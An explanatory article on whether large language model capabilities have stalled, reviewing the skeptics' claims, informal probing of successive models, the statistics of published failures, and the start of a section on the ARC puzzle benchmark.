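# The argument that AI capabilities have been flat for years: the skeptics' evidence and the forecasters' trend lines

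## What skeptics mean by flat progress

The dispute over flat progress in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then adapt to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some researchers and commentators hold that these models have gained little general ability for years, despite what companies announce. Forecasters describe exponential growth in the same models. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but much of the dispute arises because different skeptics use "flat" for different claims, and a result that refutes one claim may not refute another.

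### Terms and models

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text through a network and adjust the network until it predicts each next word well. Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), describes the second stage, post-training, as a refinement that makes the model better at specific types of task. A reasoning model is an LLM whose post-training has taught it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

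Many of the graphs in this dispute have a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal amounts (10, 20, 30). On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so that 1, 2, 4 and 8 sit at even intervals. People use such an axis because it turns exponential growth into a straight line. If a quantity Q starts at Q₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months

Q(t) = Q₀ · 2^(t/T), and therefore log₂ Q(t) = log₂ Q₀ + t/T.

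The right-hand equation describes a line with slope 1/T, so a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line. A trend that bends toward the horizontal on such a graph is growing more slowly than an exponential, but it may still be growing a lot.

Most of the landmark releases are OpenAI's. It published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. GPT-3.5, which ran the first version of ChatGPT, followed in 2022, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Reasoning models began with o1 in late 2024. OpenAI then released GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) have built rival models. Current frontier models include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out on September 3, 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on September 22.

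### Four claims under one name

Skeptics who call progress flat may mean any of these:

1. General reasoning has not improved since GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.
2. It has improved, but only in moderate steps.
3. It has improved, but not exponentially.
4. Test scores rise while usefulness does not.

The bluntest statement of the view that AI reasoning has not improved is a comment on Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a post of predictions on LessWrong, an online forum long interested in AI risk. The commenter recalls looking at GPT-3.5 in 2022 and being unable to imagine how progress could stop short of superintelligence. Two and a half years later, he no longer had that impression. He thought the paradigm had "harnessed most of its general-reasoning potential at 3.5" and that everything since was superficial. The commenter is almost certainly Ruthenis, because when a reader asked what would change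 his mind, he linked to a list that another participant called "Thane's list".

Ruthenis grants in the comment that the models solve ever more complicated math and coding puzzles, and he says he doesn't think them useless. But he holds that GPT-3.5 was already "fundamentally capable" of all of this. His post argues that LLMs are good at scattered individual problems whose solutions are in their training data, and at problems close to those. More training adds to the set of problems they can solve. He also singles out agency, by which he means staying on target through a long task after it has outgrown the patterns the model memorized. He thinks LLMs are about as bad at this as they were at the time of GPT-3.5.

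A better exam score can't refute this, since Ruthenis can attribute any score to a larger stock of memorized solutions. Success in a field where a computer can check the answers can't refute it either. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, he argues that the skills a model learns by being rewarded for answers that pass an automatic check do not carry over to other fields. Evidence against him would be a current model solving a new kind of problem that GPT-3.5 cannot solve, however many hints and attempts it gets. The problem would have to be absent from the training data and outside the easily checked fields.

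Even that leaves a skeptic some room to avoid being proved wrong, because nobody can try every possible hint on GPT-3.5. A reader of the "Thane's list" exchange made a similar complaint. The items on the list, such as beating a Pokémon game at the first try or making human decision-makers superfluous, came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental ability. The reader said the list therefore offered no intermediate test, and Ruthenis would concede only once the argument was over. Another participant replied that people have often taken some task as proof of general intelligence and then seen a narrow program do it, with chess as the standard example, so a cautious skeptic should ask for tests close to AGI. The participant accepted that such a skeptic may get no warning until the last moment. The complaint still seems fair for anyone who wants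 to use the claim for planning. Ruthenis does offer one earlier test in the post itself, where he says that if LLMs came to solve mathematics, this might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

At least one person who doubted that LLMs could reason generally changed position in response to evidence. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post of June 2024, a contributor reviewed research in which LLMs failed badly at planning, scheduling and unfamiliar visual puzzles, and asked whether the limitation was real and whether larger models would overcome it. After OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, the same contributor published *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. The contributor acknowledged in a footnote that the comparison with earlier models is not quite like for like, because o1-preview uses much more computing power on each answer, but thought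 this made little difference to whether LLMs can reason generally at all. It may reasonably matter more to someone who asks, as Ruthenis does, whether the underlying network has become smarter.

Another strong version of the claim does not mention any particular model. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, LLMs "have made no progress" on six problems that researchers must solve to reach AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. This is much stronger than the modest claim that nobody has solved these problems, and a measured fall in error rates on fixed tasks would be enough to refute it for reliability.

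**Moderate steps.** Most skeptics make a weaker claim, that AI has improved only moderately. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the field's best-known critic, wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that AI companies were "making mild improvements but not solving the core problems". By core problems he means unreliability, occasional absurd reasoning and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. His example was Grok 3, for which xAI had used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. When he tried it, it reported an earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had not happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

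Others in the spring of 2025 expressed the same view by comparing models. They saw a moderate improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and another from GPT-4 to o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Ruthenis's post, as distinct from his comment below it, mostly reads this way too. He calls GPT-4.5 subtly better than GPT-4, admits in a footnote that it slightly exceeded his expectations, and predicts that GPT-5 will be an even smaller improvement.

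The usual yardstick for "moderate" progress is the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A skeptic who calls recent progress moderate would have to concede if a later model improved on its predecessor as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, on a measure both sides had agreed on beforehand. That would be a fair test of a single advance, but it would not measure the total progress over several. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote that in five years models had gone from barely stringing a paragraph together to solving math problems at the level of early PhD students. He thought that both continued rapid growth and a slowdown were possible from there. A skeptic can accept his description and still call every release a disappointment, particularly when releases come every few months.

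**Not exponential.** In April 2024, Marcus's *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* disputed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that the capabilities of LLMs were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus checked the study Mollick had linked and found that it measured efficiency. The study found that the computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. It did not measure how quickly the best performance rises.

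Marcus then plotted the scores he could find. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and professional subjects, he saw a huge jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, another to GPT-4, and very little improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, the version OpenAI had just released. He acknowledged that a score near the top of a test has little room left to rise, so he also looked at Connections, a New York Times word puzzle on which the models were still far below bright humans. He again found a large gain up to GPT-4 and a modest one afterwards. He was right to call the MMLU result tentative, because the thirteen months between GPT-4 and the new Turbo model are too short a period to show whether a trend has ended or only paused between two generations of models.

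Whether growth counts as exponential depends on the unit, which is a problem for both skeptics and forecasters. Suppose the longest task that a model can finish goes from 1 minute to 2, 4 and 8 minutes in successive years. That growth is exponential in minutes but linear if we count doublings, which go 0, 1, 2, 3. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and nothing about the models makes one scale the right one. A percentage score doesn't settle the question, because it can't pass 100 and so can't grow exponentially for long. Claims that capability has doubled, or that it is not growing exponentially, therefore have no definite meaning until someone names the quantity being measured.

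The claim can be tested once both sides agree on what to measure. It fails if the measurements stay on a straight line on a logarithmic graph for several years, including those made after someone has drawn the line. Ge and colleagues took this approach in February 2026, when they fitted an S-shaped curve to the forecasters' own measurements.

The forecasters claim that the length of task a frontier model can complete has grown exponentially since 2019 and now doubles within months. The evaluation group METR calls this length the model's time horizon. They also claim that combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen faster since 2024 than before. They argue that if these trends hold, models will soon carry out projects that take skilled people weeks.

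**Scores and usefulness.** A skeptic can accept all of those graphs and still doubt that they measure anything people need. *gpt-4 prediction: it won't be very useful*, an essay written before GPT-4's release, is an early example. Its author declined to bet on the model's scores, arguing that nobody could make more than a trivially informed forecast of them, and predicted instead that it would not be very useful.

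Marcus had given a reason for this kind of doubt in his March 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall", which he quotes at length in the 2025 article. The scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power, concern the prediction of words. He argued that the measures that had improved did not capture comprehension. Ruthenis says much the same about the scaling laws and expects future models to bring "meaningless benchmark jumps", but he doesn't make the full claim, since he also expects LLMs to be very useful tools by the 2030s. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interpreted the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

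Skeptics claim that AI models have not become more useful, which is different from claiming that their usefulness is low. Evidence against the claim has to compare models from different dates. If the same kind of worker, on the same kind of job, finishes more with a 2026 model than with a 2023 model, usefulness has risen, even if it still falls short of the advertising. AI companies' sales are weaker evidence, because people also pay for entertainment and out of curiosity. The output or profit of the firms that buy the models would be stronger evidence than sales.

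### When the gains are supposed to have stopped

Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the GPT-3 paper appeared to no fanfare and a good deal of scoffing. OpenAI had trained a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and got moderate gains on benchmarks where the model was given few or no worked examples. By Gwern's account, the consensus was "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". But Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, concluded from the same paper that simply training a bigger model would improve its performance on a large variety of practical tasks. In November 2021, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained in *larger language models may disappoint you* that everyone else seemed either too impressed by the idea of scaling or not impressed enough.

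After GPT-4 came out, the alleged plateau had a later starting point. Marcus, who had written of a wall in March 2022, agreed in April 2024 that GPT-4 was vastly better than GPT-3, and was open to the idea that some capabilities had doubled at times between 2020 and 2023. But he disputed that such progress had continued in the thirteen months since GPT-4's release. The title of his 2022 essay had suggested an immediate halt, though the essay itself did not quite predict one, saying that the scaling laws "might not hold forever."

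In late 2024 doubts spread inside the industry. Marcus quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who reminded an audience that scaling laws are empirical observations, not physical laws. Nadella doubted only one method of improving models, and he recommended scaling the computing power that a model uses while it answers instead. Much of what people have since cited as evidence of a general stall also concerns a single method. After GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4, the machine-learning author Andriy Burkov wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, that unless a model is trained to reason, "increasing its size no longer provides benefits". His claim excludes reasoning models, which by then made up much of what the companies were working on.

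According to Newport, the companies found after GPT-4 that larger models and more pretraining text were bringing smaller gains, so from the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training. They could still report progress, but the improvements were much narrower than before. His New Yorker article, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, presented this view to a general audience in August 2025, the month GPT-5 was released. It said that after GPT-4 "progress seemed to slow", and that for more than two years OpenAI brought out specialized releases that the public found hard to follow. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT 5 has AI just plateaued* drew attention to the engineering around the models. Software firms had been making LLMs more reliable by prompting them several times or combining several of them, and GPT-5 had a similar component, a router, built in. Whether a gain from such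 a component counts as progress in AI depends on whether the question is about the network or the product.

| Date | Source | What had stalled, or fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Readers of the GPT-3 paper, as Gwern recalls | The gain over GPT-2, given a model 100 times larger |
| March 2022 | Marcus | Comprehension, as opposed to word prediction |
| April 2024 | Marcus | Gains since GPT-4 on MMLU and Connections |
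| Late 2024 | Andreessen, in Marcus | Capabilities of current models, at a common ceiling |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | General reasoning and agency, since GPT-3.5 |
| April 2025 | Burkov, in Willison | Benefits of size without training in reasoning |
| August 2025 | The New Yorker | The pace of general progress after GPT-4 |
| February 2026 | Ge and colleagues | Exponential growth, against an S-shaped curve |
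| September 2026 | Naam | Results on OpenAI's real research tasks |

No prominent skeptic appears to date the start of the flat stretch to 2020. Critics that year complained that GPT-3 had gained little over GPT-2, but they could not yet judge later models. The post on six unsolved problems comes closest, since it denies that any LLM has made progress on them, but it doesn't give a year when progress stopped. Ruthenis dates the start to 2022. Marcus and Newport date it to 2023, after GPT-4, so they agree with the forecasters about the gains between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and dispute only what came later.

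## Informal probing: simple questions put to successive models

Much of the evidence for flat progress comes from informal probes, in which someone asks a model a question a child could answer, publishes the mistake, and does it again when the next model comes out. These probes have no fixed sample of questions and no scoring rule. Marcus's tests of Grok 3, with the false earthquake and the mislabelled bicycle, are examples. The method costs almost nothing and anyone can copy it. People have done so since 2020, which is long enough to check whether later models still make the early mistakes.

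### The questions and the answers

The 2020 version of GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed in, rather than answering questions as a chatbot does. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, therefore wrote the openings of very short stories and had GPT-3 finish them. In one, you accidentally pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. It looks fine, you can't smell anything because of a cold, and you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, taken from a 1972 doctoral thesis, Janet wants to buy Jack a top, but Penny tells her not to because he already has one. The natural ending is that Jack will make her take it back, but GPT-3 wrote that he would get a top.

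The article by Marcus and Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, printed six of these failures. They said that GPT-2 had exactly the same weaknesses, and that a hundred times more training data had helped "only a bit". The claim that progress was nearly flat therefore dates back to GPT-3, and it was based on probes from the start.

For *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), software engineer Kevin Lacker pasted in OpenAI's recommended sample questions and answers to establish the format, then asked plain questions of his own. GPT-3 correctly gave the number of eyes on a giraffe and the president of the United States in 1801. But it also answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster, that Lacker's foot has two eyes, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president in 1600. When he asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. It could write a line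 of code to reverse a list, but it got the order wrong when he gave it eight numbers to reverse.

Two years later, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported nonsense questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3. GPT-3 answered that the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that Egypt had been carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on October 13, 2017. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 gave no sign of noticing that the questions were absurd.

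Counting letters and words became a standard probe a little later. The best-known version asks how many r's there are in "strawberry", and in 2024 popular chatbots often answered two. Part of the reason is that before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, so the model never receives the letters one by one. In the comments on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a LessWrong post, readers worked through some of Marcus's counting questions. GPT-4 named the wrong word as the third word of a sentence. But one reader found that it could give the third digit of the third three-digit prime number, which the older ChatGPT could not, so its trouble seemed to be with strings of text rather than counting itself. Tokens don't fully explain the mistake about the third word, because spaces mark where words begin and end. Whatever the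 cause, one reader was reluctant to call a system superintelligent if it could not reliably count to three.

More recent reports tend to concern facts and dates. In the spring of 2025, one skeptic's list of errors from everyday use included a failure to recognize that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024. That August, a reader of *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025), a post on a linguistics blog, described testing chatbots by asking for the baseball pitcher Bobby Mathews's earned run average in 1886. The answer, 3.96, is in public tables. ChatGPT answered, wrongly, that Mathews did not play that year. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, got it right. The reader then asked about 1878, when Mathews did not play for a major league team, and got a number anyway.

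### What happened to the old questions

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander put Marcus's questions to a newer version of GPT-3. *My Bet* (2022) covers two sets of questions, the first being nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in January 2020. When a prompt added one trophy to two on a table, GPT-2 had given the total as five, and it had completed a prompt about someone from Hamburg by saying the person spoke fluent English. The newer GPT-3 answered three and German. Alexander scored GPT-3 at between five and seven out of nine, depending on strictness. One of the doubtful cases was a prompt about a person from Trenton, New Jersey, who "speaks fluent" Spanish in GPT-3's completion. Alexander thought this a fair guess, since Americans don't usually tell each other that they speak English. When he asked instead for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English.

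The second set was the six prompts from the 2020 article.

| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020, from Marcus and Davis | Newer GPT-3 in 2022, from Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table |
| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Goes to court in the bathing suit | Does the same, but admits that it is not normal dress |
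| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes." | They are at the dry cleaner's |
| Jack already has a top | "He will get a top." | "He will like a bottom." |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Someone founds a cremation association | The ash makes it more bitter |

Alexander gave it four and a half out of six. He argued more broadly that each failure tends to disappear in the next model, within a year or two. He added that this did not prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, since a slightly better version of a very crude chatbot would also fix some failures and still be crude.

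In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), Marcus conceded that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he denied any qualitative change. He also reported, without giving a count, that Davis had tested InstructGPT, then the current version of GPT-3, on all the questions from their 2020 article and found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had. InstructGPT gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some earlier mistakes, but it also got some questions wrong that the old version had got right.

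Davis noticed that the two reruns might differ because Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model had failed, so he could find improvements but not regressions. This bias can be large because GPT-3 picks its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. If it gets a certain kind of question right half the time, and someone retries only the prompts it failed, about half will seem to have been fixed even if the model hasn't changed. Alexander's four and a half out of six is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and Davis's rerun had the better design.

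In March 2023 the post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all fifteen of Alexander's questions correctly after a short instruction to keep its answers brief. Fifteen successes in a row are informative, because a model with a true error rate of 20% on such questions would manage them only about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035). Hofstadter's nonsense questions stumped models for an even shorter time. Readers of *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong post replying to him, noted that ChatGPT handled his examples as soon as it came out, with no special instructions.

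OpenAI may have seen the questions before. By 2023 they had been on the internet for years, and one reader strongly suspected that the company had deliberately put them into GPT-4's training data. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reports an earlier complaint by the economist Gary Smith. GPT-3 had given him confident stories about North Korea's economy to explain a meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets. Some weeks later, it gave the same sensible reply every time to the same question, saying there was no known reason for the correlation. Smith suspected that OpenAI's hired labellers had caused the change.

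OpenAI disclosed that it paid people to write and rank answers when it made InstructGPT, but such training changes a model's behavior on many questions, whether or not Smith's are among them. To prove patching, someone would have to show that a model answers the published question but fails close variants of it. Alexander checked each of his prompts against a similar one of his own and concluded that nobody had inserted Marcus's examples. A reader who reworded a couple of them for GPT-4 saw no drop in performance. Another reader pointed out that the web pages containing Marcus's prompts also contain GPT-3's bad answers, so a model that copied them would repeat the mistakes. Patching therefore remained a suspicion in these exchanges, but the variants were few, and Marcus is right that nobody outside the company could inspect the training data.

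Newer models stopped failing the particular questions, but some kinds of failure recurred on different ones. In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised GPT-3's scores on reasoning tests. Davis's first test of the prompt asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 reasoned its way to an answer of nine months. A reader testing GPT-4 found that it had learned to pick out the nth word of a sentence counting from the start, but not from the end. The chatbot that supplied a baseball statistic for the year 1878 when tested in 2025 made much the same mistake as GPT-3 did in 2020, when it named a president for the year 1600.

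### From "it still makes silly mistakes" to "it has not improved"

In April 2024, Marcus used probes as evidence of a plateau. He thought the problems he had warned about in 2022, such as hallucinations and stupid errors, had not been solved, and he showed a new blunder from GPT-4 Turbo. He concluded that in many ways the qualitative evidence looked the same as before.

The trouble with this inference is that a collection of failures would look the same even if the models had improved a lot. If a model fails a share p of simple questions, and each try is independent, the chance that a person sees at least one failure in n tries is

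P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that fails 20% of the time will almost certainly fail at least once in 50 tries. A successor that fails 2% of the time, a tenfold improvement, still has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 tries.

| Error rate | Chance of at least one failure in 50 tries | Average number of failures in 50 tries | Average tries needed to collect six failures |
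|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.999% | 10 | 30 |
| 2% | 64% | 1 | 300 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 0.1 | 3,000 |

The last column matters most for published collections of failures. Finding six examples for an article takes ten times as much work with the better model, but the article reads the same. When millions of people use a chatbot every day, somebody will find six failures within minutes at any of these error rates and post them.

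The same 50 tries would distinguish the two models if the tester reported how many failed. The model with the 20% error rate makes five or more mistakes about 98% of the time, while the model with the 2% rate does so about 0.3% of the time. Probing can therefore measure progress, but not when people publish the failures without the number of attempts.

This also explains why a bet that Marcus proposed in 2022 could not have settled the dispute. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. The dispute is about how often the models make glaring errors, which the bet would not have measured, and Marcus himself allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer per attempt than GPT-3.

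Marcus and Davis were more open about their sample than most people who post such examples. They published all of the roughly 150 prompts in their sample and noted that the prompts were designed to be hard and were not representative or systematic. They had first tried candidate prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled sensibly, without keeping a record. This selection makes sense for finding weak points, but it means that the share of failures in their list can't serve as an error rate.

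It is also often unclear which model failed. One reader of the GPT-4 post complained that people kept reporting on GPT-4 when they had tried GPT-3.5. Companies tend to give free users a weaker model than paying users, so someone who tests a new release through a free account may be testing an older or smaller model. If they do this at each release, the best model can improve for some time before they notice.

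Few of the people who tested models with these questions also tried them on humans. Lacker asked GPT-3 five weight comparisons, of which it got four right, and guessed that a human would score close to 100%. He was probably right about toasters and pencils. But Hofstadter's first question, about walking across the English Channel, turned out to have an answer. An asylum seeker once walked from France to England through the Channel Tunnel, in about 11 hours according to a reader who looked it up. Another reader tried a children's riddle on GPT-3: if builders make a red house from red bricks and a blue house from blue bricks, what do they make a greenhouse from? People often say green bricks, but GPT-3 said glass. The reader admitted picking the riddle because he expected GPT-3 to do well, whereas the usual selection problem is that testers pick questions they expect the model to fail. Alexander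 gives a better example from his own experience. While mocking GPT-3's answer about Jack's top, he wrote a sentence containing the words "the top prompt", and misread it both times he edited the post.

### Whether a failed prompt shows a missing ability

Defenders of the models have a more basic objection, which Gwern raised in *The Scaling Hypothesis* when he argued that bad prompts had held down GPT-3's measured performance. He thought the question was whether any prompt could make it work, so a critic who found one that didn't had shown little. He is also known for saying that sampling from a model can prove that it has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. If one wording reliably produces correct answers to new questions of some type, the model can do that type of question, but a failure may only be the result of bad wording.

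The argument was strong for the GPT-3 of 2020. As nostalgebraist explained in 2021, OpenAI had trained it only to predict how a text continues, and the writers of its training texts were often ignorant, joking or confused. To predict such texts well, a model has to reproduce the writers' mistakes where the context calls for them. When GPT-3 writes that the drinker of cranberry juice dies, it may have learned that a story which mentions a bad cold and an odd mixture is usually about poison. One tester wrote a scene in which he quizzed the physicist Stephen Hawking and let GPT-3 continue it. GPT-3 had Hawking get a question about cookies on plates wrong, then wrote the tester's next line, in which the tester corrected Hawking and gave the right answer.

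So prompts tend to understate what a model can do. Nostalgebraist also identified a bias that can overstate progress. Larger models are better at inferring the intended task from a prompt, so when a new model does better on an old probe, part of the gain may come from inferring the task better rather than performing it better. He preferred to train a model briefly on the task itself, which removes the need to infer it. The choice of method can matter a great deal. On most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3, working from a few examples in a prompt, did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts had revealed, or its extra size had added very little.

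Marcus and Davis had expected this objection. They showed that GPT-3 would call the juice safe if they first explained that some actions have serious consequences and then offered it a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one. But they argued that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. Someone testing the model already knows the answer and can keep rewording the question until the model gives it, but someone who needs advice about mixing drinks can't.

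The two sides are partly answering different questions here. Gwern's point holds against the claim that LLMs lack an ability altogether, which no list of failures can establish. But a failure under ordinary wording is direct evidence for the claim that people can't rely on the models, whether or not a clever prompt works.

Hofstadter's nonsense questions became the most thorough test of the prompting argument. In their replies, people first told GPT-3 that some questions would be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". Opinions differed on how well this worked. One reader found that GPT-3 then gave the same reply to a sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents, apparently treating anything it couldn't answer as nonsense. Another reader set the software to generate twenty answers and keep the most probable. This version mostly answered that there was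 no record of the thing in question, which was fair, but it also answered "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, a sensible question whose answer is no.

Another reader objected that the warning gave too much away. Nonsense questions are rare, perhaps 1 in 10,000, but once someone has announced that nonsense is coming, the probability might be 1 in 3. By Bayes' rule, the final odds equal the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Without the warning, being 80% sure that a question is nonsense, which is odds of 4 to 1, requires evidence about 40,000 times likelier under nonsense than under sense (4 × 9,999). With the warning, the evidence need only be 8 times likelier (4 × 2). A simple trick, such as noticing that "Obama" and "prime number" rarely occur together, might provide a factor of 8, but a factor of 40,000 seems to require some grasp of what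 the words mean.

It's a good argument, and within months ChatGPT apparently passed its test by handling the examples without being given any warning. Hofstadter later changed his mind about these systems. In an interview that *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* discusses, he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

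The prompting defense has also weakened over time. A raw text predictor may fail because it is imitating a confused writer, but companies now train chatbots specifically to work out what people want and answer it. When one of these chatbots fails a clear question in ordinary wording, there is less reason to blame the prompt. The prompt may still be at fault in some cases. One set of later probes asked who ruled Germany on December 7, without giving a year, and required a very short answer. A reader suggested that newer models treated the format as that of an automatically graded exam, in which Hitler would be a sensible guess.

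### What probes show that scores do not

Skeptics can accept all of this arithmetic and still defend the method. Developers know the popular benchmarks and can prepare their models for them, but a question made up this morning can't be in any model's training data.

Skeptics also care about which errors occur, not only how many. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis rejects the common reply that humans have weak spots too. He argues that a person may be bad at a whole subject, but an LLM can do one task and fail another so similar that any human who could do the first could do the second. He takes this as support for his view that the models rely on memorized solutions. A falling error rate would therefore not trouble him much, but he would be troubled by fewer cases in which a model solves the hard version of a problem and fails the easy one. Nobody in these exchanges counted such cases from one model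 to the next.

The arithmetic even supports skeptics' complaints about reliability. Suppose a job has 50 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and nobody checks the work. A model that fails 2% of steps finishes the job 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), which few employers would accept from a person. The older model, which fails 20% of steps, would finish about once in 70,000 attempts, so the same example shows how much a tenfold reduction in the error rate can matter.

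Marcus's main complaint in 2022 was about reliability, and probes show that this problem is not solved. They also support the view that the models are not yet AGI. One commenter argued that critics may fairly move on to new failures after each model, because nobody has an exact definition of human flexibility and the only available test is to find what is still missing. That seems right for AGI, but the old failures are the relevant ones for judging whether GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.

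Hands-on testing can also make progress look larger than it is. Ruthenis warns that a more pleasant personality makes a model seem smarter. He guesses that this mostly explains why people loved an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he saw the same thing when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's manner and users reported that it felt much more intelligent. He had a similar experience with Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing long reports, whose summaries seemed dense and clever until he learned to recognize the filler. He describes a related effect in brainstorming, where the user picks out the good ideas, ignores the rest, and gives the model credit for the selection. He later said that he meant immediate impressions of a new release, not careful comparisons. His evidence is his own experience and other people's reactions, so he hasn't shown how large the effect is, but it is a reason to distrust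 judgments of a new model based on a short conversation, whether they come from enthusiasts or skeptics.

### A stricter version of the method

Most of these faults have simple remedies. A tester would write the questions in advance, keep them private so that no developer could train on them, and try them on ordinary people first. The tester would then ask old and new models every question several times, recording the exact model and settings. Graders would mark the answers without knowing which model had written them, which would also keep a pleasant style from influencing the marks. Companies withdraw old models, so someone has to save their answers beforehand.

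Testers need more questions to detect smaller differences between models. Fifty per model are enough to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 2%, but telling 2% from 1% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 per model, too many to type in by hand. As models get better, an afternoon of probing therefore reveals less about whether they are still improving.

Some people have tried or proposed more careful versions of these tests. The baseball fan asks each new chatbot the same questions, though he has now published them. A reader of Alexander's blog proposed that a small panel write questions about the film *Jaws* and ask humans first. Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would stop muddling simple scenes within three years. The *Gary Marcus* index page on Alexander's blog lists a post titled "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months" and a later one titled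 "Now I Really Won That AI Bet", which suggests that even a bet on agreed terms left some room for argument.

SimpleBench, which the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained released in 2024, comes closest to the full design. It has about 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday situations, with tricks like those Marcus and Lacker used. Its makers keep most of the questions private and run each model several times. When it came out, people without special training scored about 84%, and the best model, o1-preview, about 42%. By the end of 2025 the best model scored roughly 75%. It still got about one question in four wrong, so a writer could easily find enough silly mistakes for an article.

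## Fixed tests: scores that stayed near zero, then rose

Benchmarks avoid the main faults of informal probes because their makers fix the questions and scoring rule before anyone tests a model. Skeptics also cite benchmarks, usually ones on which LLMs scored close to zero while ordinary people did well. Their favorite has been ARC, a set of visual puzzles.

### Puzzles that resist memorization

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The example below is a simplified version of a puzzle from the public training set. Dots are black cells, G is green and Y is yellow.

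```
Example 1                  Example 2                  Test grid

. . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . . . .
. G G G .    . G G G .     . G G G .    . G G G .     G G G . G G G
. G . G . -> . G Y G .     . G . . . -> . G . . .     G . G . G . G
. G G G .    . G G G .     . G G G .    . G G G .     G G G . G . G
. . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . . . .
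```

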